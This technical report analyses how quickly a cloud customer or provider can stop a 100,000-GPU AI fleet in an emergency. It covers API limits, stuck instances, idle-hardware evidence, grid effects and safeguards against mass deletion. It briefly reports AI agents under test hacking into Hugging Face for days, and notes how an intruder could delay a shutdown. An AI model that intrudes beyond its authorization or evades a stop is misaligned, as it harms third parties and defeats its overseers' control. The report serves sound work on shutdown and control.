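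According to *Hardware Reclamation for Stopped Bare Metal Instances*, Oracle reclaims a stopped bare-metal instance's server after 48 hours. A customer who stops a fleet because of a false alarm can therefore restart it within that time without finding new servers.

When a customer stops or deletes an instance, Google Cloud always gives the operating system a short time to shut down and then forces the shutdown. "Graceful shutdown" is an additional wait before this period and is off by default. According to Google Cloud's *About graceful shutdown*, customers can set it to anything from one second to six hours, so that a long computation or a database can finish its work.

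During the extra wait, the instance is in the `PENDING_STOP` state and its programs keep running. A training program that doesn't react could keep its GPUs busy for the full six hours.

Google allows at most 8,000 instances per project and region to be in graceful shutdown at a time, and the example fleet has 12,500. If every machine used the full six hours, the first 8,000 would finish after six hours and the other 4,500 after 12. Google does not say whether it refuses the requests beyond 8,000 or handles them without the extra wait.

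Google's cap of 500 stop operations in progress could make this much worse. If each instance occupied one of the 500 places throughout its graceful shutdown, stopping the fleet would take:

12,500 × 6 ÷ 500 = 150 hours

The higher limit of 8,000 suggests that Google does not count waiting instances this way, at least for deletions. But a customer who relies on graceful shutdown should check this before an emergency.

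The customer can easily skip the extra wait by adding `noGracefulShutdown=true` to each request or using the matching option in the console or command-line tool. If the customer forgets, a second request with the option ends the wait for that instance. Repeating the requests for the whole example fleet adds about eight minutes at the hypothetical quota of 1,500 requests per minute.

In certain cases, Google Cloud does not let customers skip or end a graceful shutdown in a managed instance group. Large fleets are often in such groups, so this restriction can matter more than the flag. The safest course is to leave graceful shutdown off on machines the customer may need to stop quickly. According to Google Cloud's *Disable graceful shutdown in a Compute Engine instance*, customers can turn it off without restarting an instance, but only before the wait begins.

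An intruder with permission to update instances could delay a stop by turning on graceful shutdown and setting it to six hours, so an emergency script for Google Cloud should always include the option to skip graceful shutdown.

Even if a user skips the extra wait, Google still sends the guest an ACPI signal and gives it a short time to respond. Google's graceful shutdown documentation describes no equivalent of AWS's option to bypass the operating system completely.

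### When providers stop machines without asking

Cloud providers already stop customers' machines on their own initiative, often with little regard for what the guest is doing. On Google Cloud, three kinds of event prevent a graceful shutdown or cut short one that has already begun:

- Google takes back a Spot VM or an older type called a preemptible instance.
- Maintenance begins on the host, and the customer's settings call for the instance to stop.
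- The host has an error.

In all three cases, the six hours that the customer configured no longer apply. Azure can also impose events on a virtual machine. Microsoft's *Scheduled events* lists eviction, deletion, a reboot, a move to another host and a "freeze" that pauses the machine for a few seconds.

Spot instances are the clearest example of how a provider reclaims a running instance, because customers agree in advance that it can do so at short notice.

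When Google Cloud reclaims a Spot VM, it first issues a notice that programs on the machine can read. By default, the notice period is zero seconds, so the ACPI shutdown signal follows immediately. The guest then has up to 30 seconds to shut down. If it is still running after that, Google sends a second ACPI signal, "Mechanical Off", which corresponds to cutting the power. Customers can instead choose a notice period of 120 seconds, an option described in Google Cloud's *Create and use Spot VMs*. The guest can then keep running for at most about two and a half minutes after the notice.

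AWS gives two minutes' warning before it interrupts a Spot Instance. It publishes the warning through EventBridge and on the instance. AWS's *Spot Instance interruption notices* recommends that programs check for it every five seconds. AWS sends these notices on a best-effort basis, so an instance can shut down without one. If the customer has chosen hibernation, it begins immediately instead of after two minutes. Azure gives about 30 seconds' warning.

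The notice periods run in parallel. If Google reclaimed 12,500 Spot VMs at the same moment with default settings, each guest would have the same 30 seconds, and the whole fleet could be off in little more than that. The control plane would also need time to start the reclaims. The three providers do not publish how many machines they have reclaimed at once or how long it took, so the notice periods give only a lower bound on the time a mass reclaim takes.

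Reclaims can also fail. In Google's outage of May 2025, Spot VMs got stuck partway through termination. According to AWS, when EC2 fails to terminate a Spot instance, the scheduled termination time remains visible on the machine after it has passed. A script that reads only that time would wrongly treat the instance as stopped.

Most frontier training runs probably do not use Spot machines, since losing one can interrupt the whole job. But Spot reclamation shows that a provider can stop a running instance within seconds of deciding to, without a customer request or any action by the guest operating system. The main obstacle to doing the same with ordinary instances is permission, because customers pay full price on the understanding that the provider will not take the machines away.

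### One command to every server

A provider's operators can bypass the public API with internal tools that contact hosts directly. They usually use these tools to install updates or restart small groups of servers, but an operator could also stop a fleet or an entire data center by selecting every host in it.

The time this takes depends mostly on how many hosts the tool contacts at once. If it handles w hosts in parallel and each takes d seconds, reaching N hosts takes:

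N × d ÷ w

If the tool contacts 500 hosts at a time and each takes two seconds (both invented values), reaching the whole example fleet takes 50 seconds. If the tool instead sends its command to 50 relay servers, and each relay passes it to 250 hosts in the same way, all the relays can finish about two seconds after they receive it. Sending the command therefore need not, by itself, take more than a minute.

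On May 27, 2014, an operator at Joyent, a cloud company, accidentally sent a reboot command to every server in a data center. Joyent's *Postmortem for outage of us-east-1* describes how the operator was using a tool that runs commands on many machines to update some newly installed servers, and meant to reboot only those. The operator mistyped the command, and the tool sent the reboot to all the servers "without delay" and without asking for confirmation.

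Joyent gives a single time, 20:13 UTC, for the reboot of all the machines. It does not report the number of servers or the time between the first and last reboots, so the case shows that one command can reach a whole data center but not exactly how fast.

The recovery is better documented:

| Event | Time after the reboot |
| --- | --- |
| First customer instances back | 20 minutes |
| 80 percent back | 32 minutes |
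| More than 90 percent back | 59 minutes |
| API back | 77 minutes |
| Last customer instances back | 149 minutes |

Most of the delay came from all the servers starting at once. Joyent's servers load their software over the network when they start, and the systems that supply it limited how much they sent. Engineers removed those limits when they saw the limits were slowing the recovery, and most instances came back over the next 20 to 30 minutes. Some older servers had a faulty network driver that failed in about one start out of ten, and operators had to reboot the servers that failed.

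A deliberate stop would leave the servers off, avoiding the rush at least until someone wanted them back. The Joyent figures are fairly encouraging for recovery from a false alarm. Four-fifths of the instances returned in about half an hour, whereas EC2's default launch limits would hold back the example fleet for 96 minutes. Joyent's instances were still assigned to their hosts, so the control plane did not have to find a host for each one.

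The command also rebooted the servers that ran Joyent's control plane. Joyent had designed the control plane to survive any two failures, but every copy failed at once. Some components could not automatically determine which records were current, and engineers had to restore those components by hand. During the outage, Joyent told customers that "very high load on the control plane" was slowing the recovery, SiliconANGLE reported.

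When an operator stops a fleet by sending a command to every host, the main danger is that the control plane's own servers could also shut down. The provider would then lose its normal way to check which machines have stopped and send another command to those that have not. The operator needs a list that includes the customer's hosts but not the provider's own.

Joyent's tool also relied on a small program that the provider ran on every server to carry out the tool's commands. Oracle has no such program on a bare-metal instance, so a similar tool there would have to send commands to the separate hardware that controls the power.

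## From an accepted request to idle hardware

When EC2 accepts a termination request, it changes the instance's state to "shutting-down", then to "terminated" once it has finished with the instance. The accelerators stop computing somewhere between these two changes, but the API does not report when. A customer who uses either change as the stop time may therefore be wrong by minutes.

### What the API state leaves out

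An instance in the "shutting-down" state may still be running shutdown scripts, although AWS has already stopped charging for it. Suppose every operating system in the example fleet takes four minutes to shut down. Five minutes after the order, AWS has accepted termination requests for 7,000 instances and stopped billing for all of them, but only the 2,200 whose requests it accepted in the first minute have shut down. The other 4,800, with 38,400 GPUs, may still be computing.

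Cleanup causes the opposite error. AWS's *Why do my GPU and bare metal Amazon EC2 instances take a long time…* explains that EC2 may still be working on an instance after its operating system has shut down. EC2 detaches the network interfaces and prepares the network disks. Instances with NVIDIA GPUs and bare metal instances need additional cleanup, so most AI fleets do too.

AWS writes this about stopping an instance, but it describes termination similarly for Capacity Blocks, which are GPU instances that customers reserve for a fixed period. According to AWS's *Launch instances using Capacity Blocks*, cleanup takes several minutes, and the instance stays in the "stopping" or "shutting-down" state until cleanup finishes. HKU SPACE's *Secure short-term GPU capacity for ML workloads with EC2 Capacity Blocks*, a repost of an AWS blog article, gives a cleanup time of about ten minutes.

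With these figures, the state reported by the API can lag far behind the hardware. Suppose each operating system takes one minute to shut down and cleanup takes another ten. AWS accepts the last request after 575 seconds, so the whole example fleet is idle after 635 seconds. The first instance does not reach "terminated" until 660 seconds, so for 25 seconds all 100,000 GPUs are idle while the API shows no terminated instances. The last instance reaches "terminated" after 20 minutes 35 seconds, ten minutes after the computation ended.

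"Terminated" is still the safer sign, because it comes after cleanup. For instances in a Capacity Block, the return of capacity to the reservation is a second sign. AWS returns it once cleanup is complete, and the customer can then launch a new instance.

### What the provider cleans

AWS does not list the additional steps for GPU and bare-metal instances. Other descriptions of AWS and Oracle servers cover part of what happens to a server between customers.

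Disks inside the host can be quick to wipe. Xebia, a consultancy, explains that AWS's Nitro hardware encrypts everything it writes to these disks, with keys that never leave the device. The device wipes a disk by deleting the keys, which leaves the encrypted data in place but unreadable, so the time needed should not depend on the size of the disk. Before the next use, the device also overwrites the first and last bytes of the disk so that the new operating system does not misread leftover data.

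The provider also needs to clear memory, including the GPUs' own memory, which may hold parts of a model. It presumably resets each GPU so that the next customer cannot read the previous customer's data. Oracle's power cycle between customers would clear both ordinary memory and GPU memory.

Firmware takes more work on bare metal because customers have more access to it. Oracle uses separate security hardware designed to wipe and reinstall the firmware each time it provisions a server. Start-up checks on AWS's bare-metal servers can also be slow, and AWS warns that an instance may take 20 minutes or more after entering the "running" state to become reachable over the network. These checks usually happen at launch, so they delay recovery from a false alarm but not the stop itself.

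Oracle describes a long recycling process for its bare-metal GPU servers, in which it wipes them, may physically repair them, and returns them to the pool of available machines. Customers who have reserved capacity for their exclusive use can choose "quick recycle", which skips the standard process and makes the host available sooner.

Quick recycle would be useful after a false alarm but is a poor choice after an intrusion, because the customer could get back the same server with the intruder's code still in its firmware. This happened to Eclypsium with its own test code in 2019. Oracle recommends the full process for shared hosts and hosts in production.

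### What the Capacity Block lead times show

The end of an AWS Capacity Block is the closest thing to a scheduled mass stop of GPU instances. According to AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML*, every block ends at 11:30 UTC on its last day, and AWS starts terminating the instances at 11:00. *How Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks work* explains that AWS uses the half hour to clean up the instances before delivering the capacity to the next customer. For the multi-instance UltraServers, termination starts 60 minutes before the block ends. AWS sends a notice through EventBridge ten minutes before termination begins.

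These lead times have to cover the shutdown, the cleanup and some margin for machines that cause trouble, so they do not measure how long a GPU instance takes to go idle. An instance might stop computing in the first minute and spend the other 29 in cleanup or waiting for its next user. AWS does not explain why UltraServers need twice as long. Perhaps it has to test the links between the instances as well as the instances themselves.

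In its announcement of Capacity Blocks, AWS says that instances enter the "shutting-down" state 30 minutes before the reservation ends and that the price excludes those 30 minutes.

The blocks are also small compared with a frontier fleet. One block can contain up to 64 instances, and an organization can have at most 256 instances across all its blocks on a given date. With eight GPUs per instance, that maximum is 2,048 GPUs, or about 2 percent of the example fleet. All blocks end at the same time of day, so AWS may terminate instances for many customers at once, but 49 organizations with 256 instances each would need blocks ending on the same day to match the example fleet's 12,500 instances. AWS does not publish how many instances it terminates at 11:00 or how quickly they shut down.

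### Instances that get stuck

AWS's automatic forced termination after "several hours" should deal with stuck instances, but some customers have reported longer waits.

*My ec2 instance is stuck in the "Shutting-down" state* (2026), a customer's post on AWS's forum, describes an instance that had been shutting down for more than 18 hours in March 2026. The customer had tried all four termination methods in the console. The accepted answer says only that the instance was later terminated "automatically".

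Another customer waited longer, according to *EC2 instance stuck in "shutting-down" state for over 72 hours*. The customer tried to stop an unresponsive instance, waited more than an hour, tried a forced stop and then terminated it. Three days later, it was still shutting down. The customer repeatedly sent termination requests with both the force option and the option to skip the operating system's shutdown. EC2 accepted each request, but its reply showed the same state before and after. In this case, at least, adding these options after the shutdown had begun had no effect, which is another reason to include both in the first request.

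These are anecdotes about two instances. Neither customer gives the instance type or says whether any program was still running. The second instance had stopped responding before the customer sent the first command, so it may already have been idle. The API shows "shutting-down" for a stuck instance whether its host is still computing and cannot receive the command, or has stopped and EC2 cannot finish the cleanup.

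AWS does not publish how often instances get stuck, but in a large fleet even a low rate matters. If the rate is 0.1 percent, about 12 of the 12,500 instances get stuck, with roughly 100 GPUs. The chance that none gets stuck, if each has the same probability p and they fail independently, is:

(1 − p)^12,500

At a failure rate of p = 0.1 percent, the chance of a clean stop is about four in a million. The rate would have to be about one in 18,000 for an even chance. These figures assume independent failures, but real failures are probably less independent, since a broken network switch could cut off a whole group of neighboring hosts at once.

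The last accelerator may therefore go idle hours after nearly all the others, but the delay adds little to the total computation. If 100 GPUs run for another six hours, they do 600 GPU-hours of work, which the full fleet does in 22 seconds. If they run for another 72 hours, they do as much work as the full fleet does in four and a half minutes.

That is a small amount if the aim is to halt a training run. It is more serious if the stuck machines are running an intruder's program or a copy of a model that the customer wants to shut down, because a single server with eight GPUs can run many large models once they are trained.

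### Why training stalls and inference shrinks

While a stop is in progress, some machines are down and others are still running. How much useful work continues depends on whether the running machines can work without the stopped ones.

*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, describes the cycle that a large training run repeats.

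1. Each GPU takes its own share of a small batch of training data and computes predictions with the current model.
2. It calculates gradients, which indicate how to adjust the model to reduce its errors.
3. All the GPUs combine their gradients in an operation called all-reduce.
4. Each GPU applies the same update, and the next cycle begins.

No GPU can start the next cycle until every GPU has finished combining gradients. If one instance goes down, the others wait for it. A single training job that spans the example fleet therefore stops making progress soon after the first instance goes down, even though AWS needs nearly ten minutes to accept the remaining requests.

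The training program still occupies the waiting GPUs and may resume, so they are not strictly idle. Training software typically sets a time limit on communication. When that limit expires, the job either fails or restarts from its latest checkpoint, sometimes on fewer machines.

Suppose the time limit is two minutes. By then, AWS has accepted termination requests for 3,400 instances, and the job tries to restart on the other 9,100. It continues to lose 20 instances per second, so if a cycle takes ten seconds, another 200 are lost before the first cycle is complete. The job cannot make progress while the terminations continue. It can recover if they end early, for instance because the customer's script gives up on refused requests and leaves several thousand instances running.

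Choukse and colleagues mention an alternative, asynchronous training, in which GPUs do not wait for one another. Such a job would slow down rather than stall as machines disappear. Asynchronous training is less common partly because it can produce a less accurate model.

Inference, or running a trained model to answer requests, usually uses many independent copies of the model. If each instance holds one copy, losing a tenth of the instances removes a tenth of the capacity, and the rest keep answering. An AI agent that uses these servers can keep working, perhaps more slowly, until the last copy stops.

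Some models need several instances per copy. AWS recommends UltraServers for the most demanding inference as well as for training. If a copy needs g instances and the customer has terminated a fraction f of the fleet in random order, the share of copies that still work is approximately:

(1 − f)^g

Under EC2's default limits, and assuming that each instance goes down as soon as AWS accepts the request, the example fleet loses its copies at these rates:

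| Time since the first request | Instances terminated | Copies left, 1 instance each | Copies left, 4 instances each | Copies left, 16 instances each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Initial burst | 1,000 | 92% | 72% | 26% |
| 1 minute | 2,200 | 82% | 46% | 5% |
| 5 minutes | 7,000 | 44% | 4% | Almost none |

A training run is the extreme case, with g equal to the whole fleet.

Terminating one instance from each copy's group first works better than terminating instances in random order. With four instances per copy, the fleet has 3,125 groups, and AWS accepts one termination for each within 107 seconds. With 16 per copy, there are fewer than 800 groups, so the initial burst is enough to break all of them. The customer needs an up-to-date list of which instances work together. The method also fails if the software can form new groups from the remaining instances, or if an intruder is running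 something else on each machine.

### How to tell that the chips are idle

The most direct evidence of whether a GPU is idle comes from its own counters. NVIDIA's tools can report how busy a GPU is and how much power it draws. The common utilization figure measures the share of time in which any program was running on the GPU, whether or not it achieved anything, so a communication program waiting for a missing machine can show 100 percent.

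Choukse and colleagues found that the counters' reliable readings were available only every 100 milliseconds. They also note that the counters do not separate one program's activity from another's, so an operator can tell from the total that something is running but not which program it is.

A customer normally reads these counters through software that runs inside the instance and stops when the operating system shuts down. When the readings stop, the machine may be off, or an intruder may have ended the monitoring program and left the GPUs working. The provider can get independent evidence from outside the operating system, for example from the power supplies in the rack.

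Power draw changes quickly when work stops. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that the power of NVIDIA's H100, for example, falls by 80 percent within milliseconds when it pauses to communicate. A training job on 50,000 GPUs might draw 35 megawatts while computing and 7 while communicating. In proportion, the power draw of the example fleet's GPUs would fall from 70 megawatts to 14.

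Power drops briefly throughout normal training, so a brief drop is not evidence of a stop. Depending on the size of the job, these drops come anywhere from more than once a second to once every few tens of seconds. Low power suggests a stop only if it lasts well beyond the longest normal drop. Even then, the job may be stalled and waiting to restart.

High power doesn't prove that a GPU is doing useful work either, because some operators deliberately keep power steady when the GPUs have nothing to do. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a small program that runs alongside training and fills gaps in the work with extra computation, drawing up to 800 watts. Choukse and colleagues built a similar program, Firefly, that could bring a GPU up to its rated power.

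NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes a related function in GB300 systems. If a workload ends abruptly, a "power burner" keeps the GPU drawing power, first at a constant level in case the work resumes and then at a gradually falling level. The GPU is idle for this report's purposes because the customer's computation has ended, but for some time it still draws more power than an idle GPU normally would.

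Meters for a whole site are even less useful. At 700 watts each, 100 busy GPUs in a dozen stuck instances draw about 70 kilowatts, which is half a percent of the 14 megawatts that the rest of the fleet would draw if it stayed switched on. To find the stuck machines, somebody has to measure individual racks or servers.

A data center can stop drawing power from the grid while all its computers keep running. On July 22, 2026, data centers in Northern Virginia switched to backup power after a power line failed, cutting their demand on the grid by about 3,800 megawatts, according to the American Public Power Association. NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American power grids, explains in its *Incident Review* that batteries or flywheels take over instantly and carry the load until generators start, so cutting the supply from the grid does not stop the servers.

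Network traffic is a useful cross-check for training, since the GPUs have to exchange gradients in every cycle. A host that sends and receives nothing for several minutes is not taking part in a distributed job, but it could still be running a program that computes within one server. EC2 also detaches the network interfaces as part of stopping an instance, so the traffic may end because of the detachment and not because the chips are idle.

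The best evidence that hardware is idle is the provider's confirmation that the server has no power. If the servers stay on, a customer can reasonably combine several signs, such as low power draw at the rack for several minutes, no network traffic and a final state in the API. Any instance whose signs disagree needs a separate check.

### Whether a sudden stop can harm the power grid

Supply and demand on a power grid must constantly match. If a large customer suddenly stops using electricity, the generators briefly produce too much, and the frequency and voltage rise. Jensen and colleagues report that a fast gas turbine can change its output by 10 to 20 megawatts per minute, while a cluster of modern accelerators may shed 80 to 95 percent of its load in a fraction of a second.

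*Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (2026) lists shutdowns and job failures among the causes of sudden drops in power demand. Sudden changes in demand can set off damaging twisting vibrations in generator shafts. Utilities may therefore limit how many megawatts per second a customer can shed, according to Choukse and colleagues. Customers whose demand differs too much from their plan may have to pay penalties or reduce their use.

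Stopping the example fleet would cut power draw by less than 140 megawatts, excluding cooling. Its GPUs draw about 70 megawatts, and Choukse and colleagues find that GPUs account for more than half of a server's power. Newer chips need more, but even at twice the power the drop would be under 300 megawatts.

If the total power draw is 140 megawatts, each instance accounts for about 11 kilowatts. At EC2's default limits, the initial burst of terminations cuts the load by 11 megawatts, and later terminations cut it by about 13 megawatts per minute. A single fast gas turbine could reduce its output quickly enough to match that steady decline.

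This slow decline would apply to independent inference servers. In a synchronous training job, all the GPUs stall when the first machines shut down, so their power could fall by 56 megawatts almost at once, however slowly the API accepts the remaining requests. The site already has to handle drops of this size every few seconds during normal training, although power recovers after those drops and would not after a stop.

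Grids have survived much larger losses of load. In the July 2024 event that NERC reviewed, data centers in one area shed about 1,500 megawatts. The frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz and returned to normal in about four minutes. Operators had to lower the voltage, but NERC found no threat to reliability. Power Magazine reports that NERC counted two more losses of over 1,000 megawatts in 2025.

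The July 2026 event was the largest of its kind on the grid that PJM operates in Virginia and neighboring states. It came in two waves because the first data centers to disconnect raised the voltage so much that others disconnected too. PJM brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, and the standard allows 30. *Large Load Risk* (Henry, 2026) puts the loss at roughly 3,000 megawatts, which is close to the size of the first wave alone.

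Stopping the example fleet would remove less than a tenth as much load from the grid as the 2024 event did. On this evidence, risk to the grid is a poor reason to delay an emergency stop of 100,000 GPUs, although the operator should still warn the utility.

The risk to the grid is greater at larger sites. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) puts AI training campuses at 300 megawatts to 10 gigawatts. An entire campus may depend on a single substation, and the local lines and transformers can be under strain even when the wider grid is not. According to Jensen and colleagues, the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, has warned that losing 2.0 to 2.6 gigawatts of data centers at once could destabilize the whole state's grid. At the same power per GPU as the example fleet, Oracle's planned clusters of 800,000 GPUs would draw about 1.1 gigawatts, and with newer chips they could come close to ERCOT's threshold.

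A campus that large may need to reduce its power gradually, but the computation does not have to continue in the meantime. Jensen and colleagues propose placing a battery and filters between each rack and the rest of the data center. When the rack's power drops, the battery absorbs the difference and releases the grid from the load little by little. If the rack falls from power P₁ to P₂, their control rule makes the power drawn from the grid follow this curve:

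P(t) = P₂ + (P₁ − P₂) × e^(−βt)

Here β is the fastest change the utility allows, as a fraction of the rack's maximum power per second. If β is 0.1, an invented value, 95 percent of the drop reaches the grid within 30 seconds. The battery absorbs (P₁ − P₂) ÷ β in total, or 5,600 joules for an H100 whose power falls by 560 watts. The capacitors in NVIDIA's GB300 power supplies store only 65 joules per GPU. They can smooth brief dips during training but not a permanent stop, which is why NVIDIA adds the power burner.

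The battery has an advantage in an emergency because it works without software. A program that fills gaps with extra computation runs inside the instance, so a forced shutdown ends it. NVIDIA's burner also depends on a software driver and might not operate if the provider removes the virtual machine or cuts the server's power. The fastest way to stop the chips could then cause the sharpest drop in demand on the grid. The operator of a gigawatt campus without batteries may do better to stop the jobs first, let the burners reduce the power, and then terminate the instances, but this works only if the software on the machines can still be trusted.

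In July 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates electricity transmission between US states, ordered NERC to submit its first enforceable standards for data centers by the end of the year. Requirements for how data centers behave during grid faults should follow in 2027. Henry reports that a NERC draft recommends ERCOT's new rules as the baseline. These rules address data centers that disconnect because of a grid fault, which differs from an operator stopping a fleet on purpose.

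They also cover the return of the load, because a rapid increase can cause trouble too. After a false alarm on EC2, the default launch limits would keep this increase slow. After an initial burst of 1,000 instances, the example fleet would add only about 1.3 megawatts per minute.

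## Safeguards against mass deletion and the provider's emergency route

A command that removes thousands of machines at once is probably more often a mistake than a response to an emergency. Cloud providers therefore limit how fast their own staff and software can take machines out of service. These internal limits are separate from the public API's rate limits and could delay a provider that uses its own tools to stop a customer's fleet.

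Mistakes during routine work are a danger for a large provider. *CAPA*, a paper by Liu, Scott and colleagues about Google's data-center networks, attributes at least 58 percent of those networks' outages since 2018 to management operations such as upgrades and repairs. An internal analysis at Google found that human error caused a meaningful share, but not most, of the company's outages from 2015 through 2018.

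### Machines removed by mistake

On the morning of February 28, 2017, an engineer investigating a slow billing system at Amazon's storage service, S3, ran a routine command to remove a few servers. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017), one of the inputs was wrong, and the command removed far more capacity than intended. The lost servers belonged to the part of S3 that records where every stored object is and the part that assigns space for new objects, and both needed a full restart.

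The command ran at 9:37 AM Pacific time, and S3 was not working normally again until 1:54 PM. AWS had not fully restarted either part in its larger regions for many years, and the restart took longer than expected. The outage also disrupted launches of new EC2 instances. For the first two hours, AWS could not update the status of individual services on its public dashboard because the software for editing the dashboard depended on S3.

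AWS concluded that its tool had let operators remove too much capacity too quickly. It slowed the tool down, though it does not give the new speed, and added a check that blocks any removal that would take part of the system below its minimum capacity. It also began to review its other internal tools for similar protections, so a tool that AWS operators might use to stop a customer's fleet may have them too.

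Google had a larger accident with software that erases disks. *Emergency Response*, a chapter of Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering*, describes a test in which engineers sent the automation two requests to retire the same small server site. On the second request, the automation looked up the machines in the rack and got an empty result, which it then used as a search filter. A filter with no conditions matches everything, so the machine database queued every machine at every site of this kind, worldwide, for erasure.

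The automation shut down and wiped many sites in less than an hour. Engineers moved users' traffic to larger sites and switched off their team's automation. They rebuilt the first site within three hours of the start, but most capacity took three days to come back and the last machines took a month or two. As at Joyent, the recovery was slow partly because the installation system could not handle thousands of machines at once.

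*Help protect your datacenters with safety constraints* (Perot and Schulman, 2018) apparently describes the same accident, but with two days of manual cleanup instead of three. The accident is useful evidence of how quickly a deliberate stop could work. Without a safeguard to stop it, a provider's automation took down probably thousands of machines, at sites around the world, within an hour.

Perot and Schulman, who worked at Google, also describe a mistaken removal that had almost no effect. A script for retiring old network switches matched all the switches that distributed incoming traffic among Google's servers, because the data it relied on had changed. Google's records listed the switches as decommissioned, but they kept carrying traffic because the change was never sent to the switches themselves. In an emergency, a provider could make the opposite mistake and leave hosts computing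 after marking the fleet as removed in its records.

The third accident involved software that prepares data centers for maintenance by moving or stopping the programs running there. On June 2, 2019, maintenance began at one location at 11:45 AM Pacific time. According to Google Cloud (2019), a bug let the software stop programs in several other locations too. Because of two configuration errors, these included the programs that control Google's network.

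The network ran on its last settings for several minutes and then lost much of its capacity. Virtual machines in four regions became unreachable, although they could keep computing without a connection. Monitoring alerted engineers within two minutes, but they did not halt the maintenance software until 1:01 PM, after finding the cause. Their diagnostic tools relied on the same congested network, and some engineers had to travel to secure facilities to get access. Full service returned at 4:10 PM.

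On average, 1.2 percent of requests to manage virtual machines failed during the outage. At that rate, stopping the example fleet would have taken about 150 retries. The failure rate may have been higher in the worst-affected regions.

Afterwards, Google Cloud promised to make its cluster software reject requests to stop programs in several physical locations at once, "regardless of origin". Taken literally, this would block even a senior engineer with a good reason. It could prevent a fleet spread over several locations from being stopped all at once, though it might not affect a fleet on one campus.

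### Limits that delay a stop and limits that prevent it

Perot and Schulman describe a more general safeguard at Google, a service established in 2009 that checks a planned action before the company's automation carries it out. The automation names the machine and the action, and the service approves or refuses and gives a reason. It can refuse because too many machines have already been removed, because the machine still has work on it, or because recent actions of the same kind caused damage.

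One of their example rules lets automation decommission at most 1 percent of a data center's traffic-distributing switches per hour. Another allows at most 5 percent of the machines that deliver web content from a data center to be rebooting at any time.

Neither rule applies to customers' instances. If the example fleet were limited to stopping 1 percent of its instances per hour, or 125, a full stop would take 100 hours. If at most 5 percent of the fleet could be down at once, a full stop would be impossible, because no more instances could be stopped while the first 625 remained down.

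The minimum capacity that AWS introduced after the S3 outage works like the second rule. A safeguard in Google's networks works the same way, normally keeping at least three-quarters of the capacity in service while engineers work on the rest. Liu and colleagues suggest having the software that assigns programs to machines reduce a service's resources gradually and never below a set threshold. This is sensible for a service that has to stay up, but a full stop requires going to zero, so someone first has to override the threshold.

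After its outage of October 2025, AWS also said it would limit how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when failed health checks trigger a switch between zones. AWS load balancers send traffic only to machines that pass regular health checks. During the outage, some healthy machines failed these checks, and the load balancers took needed capacity out of service until engineers disabled automatic switching between zones at 9:36 AM. The limit applies to the routing of traffic, so it should not slow the termination of instances.

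There is fairly good evidence that such safeguards work. Liu and colleagues describe a case in which a bug changed the intended design of every data-center network Google had, and automation began to apply the change everywhere. Rate limits let only a few operations through, and the growing backlog alerted engineers. The researchers also reviewed the serious network outages caused by management operations from 2018 to 2022 and judged that rate limits combined with monitoring had prevented or reduced the damage, or would have, in 74 percent of them.

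Serious incidents fell by 73 percent over those years, after adjusting for the size of the network. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this does not prove the safeguards caused the drop. The reviewers were also assessing their own company's system.

### The same limit slows both kinds of order

A rate limit affects an intended order and a mistaken one equally. If someone halts a mistaken deletion after d seconds, a token bucket with capacity B and refill rate r has already let through:

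loss = B + r × d

Raising r increases this loss but shortens a deliberate stop, which takes (N − B) ÷ r seconds. The table shows the loss and the stop time for the example fleet, with an initial burst of 1,000 and a mistake that someone catches after two minutes. The middle row uses EC2's default limit for terminations.

| Refill rate | Instances lost to a mistake | Time for a deliberate stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
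| 2 per second | 1,240 | 95 min 50 s |
| 20 per second | 3,400 | 9 min 35 s |
| 200 per second | All 12,500 | 58 s |

At the highest rate, the whole fleet is deleted a minute before anyone notices. AWS's public limits protect against such accidents, although AWS does not present them that way.

The best argument for keeping the limits is that mistakes probably happen much more often than emergencies, and recovering from a mistake can take longer than the delay the limits cause. S3 needed more than four hours to recover and Google's erased sites needed days, while EC2's default limit delays the stop of a 100,000-GPU fleet by less than ten minutes. A fast way to stop everything would also be useful to an attacker, who could steal the credentials for it and shut down a competitor's training run or a hospital's computers in a minute.

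A ten-minute delay also matters little if the customer takes days to notice the problem. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Satter, Seetharaman and Cai report in *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* that the intrusion lasted from July 11 to July 13, citing an interview with a Hugging Face co-founder. OpenAI told the reporters that their account contained inaccuracies but did not specify any.

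According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI began investigating the related attack on its own systems on July 19. On July 20, it realized that the break-in at Hugging Face was part of the same incident. The intrusion had been over for a week by then, so these dates show how long OpenAI took to recognize the problem, not how fast it could halt its agents after detecting one.

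API limits matter most when detection and the decision to act are fast. If monitoring catches an intruder within a minute and the person in charge immediately decides to stop the instances, a ten-minute wait for the API is nearly the whole delay. A safeguard that blocks the request outright adds more than ten minutes, because someone has to find out how to get around it.

A faulty update left many of Google's network switches in an unhealthy state, and engineers wanted to reboot them. They normally had to move traffic off each switch first, but the software that did this had frozen because so many switches had stopped responding. According to Liu and colleagues, recovery became more complicated because the engineers had to find an emergency override to reboot the switches anyway.

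### A separate route for emergencies

A provider can keep its ordinary limits and build a second, faster route for emergencies, with protections that do not depend on slowness. For instance, it could require two people to approve each emergency order and restrict each order to one customer's hosts.

Google already has parts of such a route. In the service that Perot and Schulman describe, engineers can force an approval or switch off a rule, for example to install an urgent security fix faster. Each override applies to particular machines or actions and expires automatically, so a forgotten one does not leave the data center unprotected. Liu and colleagues describe separate "breakglass" tools for Google's networks. Engineers use these in large outages, when the normal management software may be unavailable because it depends on the failed networks.

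An emergency tool should select machines from an explicit list. Google once had automation that treated an unused first disk as a sign that a machine stored no data. Engineers had left the first disk unused on one group of machines to improve performance, so the automation wiped all of those machines, including a database of several petabytes, though Google had other copies. A tool that guessed which hosts belong to a suspect customer, perhaps from their network traffic or GPU use, could make a similar mistake.

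The emergency route could also power machines off instead of deleting them, which makes a false alarm less harmful. Recovery can still take hours, as it did in the S3 outage, where the affected systems only had to restart.

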